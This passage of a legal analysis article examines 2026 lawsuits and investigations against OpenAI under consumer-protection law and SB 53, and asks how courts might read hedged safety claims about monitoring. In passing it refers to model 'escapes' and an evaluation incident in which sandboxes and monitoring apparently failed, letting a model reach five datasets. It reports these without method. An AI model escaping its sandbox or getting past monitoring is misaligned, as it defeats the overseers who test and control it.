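After joining the letter, Alabama issued a subpoena. According to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the state is investigating whether OpenAI violated its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws. The announcement focuses on conduct, namely OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products", and doesn't identify any misleading statement. For a deception claim, Alabama would also have to find something that OpenAI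 said or left out. Internal files could help by showing who knew about earlier escapes when the company was describing its safeguards.

### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI and four other AI developers under the Unfair Competition Law four days before California sued. The nonprofits want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

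The nonprofits' opening argument is nearly the opposite of California's, because they accuse the companies of building something dangerous and being "frank" about it. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its fellow plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the risk that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and write that "[u]nfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

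Disclosing a danger can keep a developer from misleading people, but it doesn't necessarily excuse unfair or unlawful practices, which the Unfair Competition Law also forbids. The suit therefore has little to do with how courts should read hedged statements.

The same warnings could help the companies in other cases. OpenAI might argue against California that nobody could have believed its models were fully under control when the whole industry kept warning about them. Bonta partly anticipates this argument, writing that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade while also assuring people that it had safeguards. A reader can accept that the technology is dangerous and still believe a company's account of its precautions, and the warnings give that reader more reason to care whether the account is true.

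### Why use general consumer law?

Most of these states had to rely on older statutes, because none of those that signed the August letter or sued before California has a framework law like SB 53. State attorneys general had also been preparing to use them. A February 2025 analysis by their national association identified consumer-protection laws as one of the primary tools for AI cases, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*.

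Bonta had a choice of laws, and the caption of his complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The complaint may still rely on SB 53, because a plaintiff can borrow a statute in the body of a complaint without naming it in the caption. Bonta's reasons for leading with general law can only be inferred, but the facts suggest several.

SB 53 is a poor fit for the attack. KQED reports that the law requires developers to tell the state only about safety incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Its ban on misleading statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. Access to five datasets falls far below the act's threshold for a catastrophe. Bonta could argue that sandboxes and monitoring are part of how OpenAI manages catastrophic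 risk, and he may well be right, but he doesn't need to prove that under the Unfair Competition Law.

The date of the attack creates another difficulty, because by July OpenAI had its newer framework in place and could say that the duty to comply no longer covered the Preparedness Framework. A claim that OpenAI broke unpublished internal policies would be even harder to bring under that duty. In a deception case, the state can cite a statement from either framework or from a blog post, and use a broken internal policy as evidence that the statement was untrue.

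General consumer law also has no good-faith exception, and it allows the injunction that Bonta wants. Money is a less convincing explanation for using it. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be $400,000, less than half of SB 53's maximum for a single violation. To reach a large sum, the state would need a count based on readers or website visits, like the one in the pelvic mesh case.

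Bonta may also have lacked the evidence for an SB 53 claim. He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and some heavily summarized incident reports. A lawsuit gives him other ways to demand records. Since SB 53 leaves other legal remedies intact, he can sue under general law first without conceding that OpenAI followed its framework.

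### What could these cases decide about hedges?

OpenAI could ask the San Francisco court to throw out the deception claim, arguing that phrases such as "robust monitoring" are too vague to mislead anyone. A ruling would help separate factual claims about AI safety from puffery. It would not establish that anyone was deceived, because at that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true.

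The court could also resolve the case without interpreting any hedged language. It might find a public nuisance and order OpenAI to test its models more safely, regardless of what the company had told the public. Or the parties might settle, as Microsoft, Eli Lilly and Wyndham did with the FTC over their data-security promises. A settlement could require OpenAI to describe its monitoring accurately, but other developers might still not know how a court would read "where appropriate".

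If the case reaches a decision on OpenAI's statements, its effect on how frameworks are read will depend largely on which of them the state can prove were deceptive. A finding that OpenAI falsely promised constant oversight in a blog post would give developers reason to avoid firm claims outside their frameworks, but it wouldn't decide what a hedged sentence inside one means. The monitoring passage in the Preparedness Framework would be a better test of that. If the state proves that readers relied on the passage and OpenAI replies that the safeguards were only "illustrative", the judge will have to decide whether that word changed what the passage conveyed.
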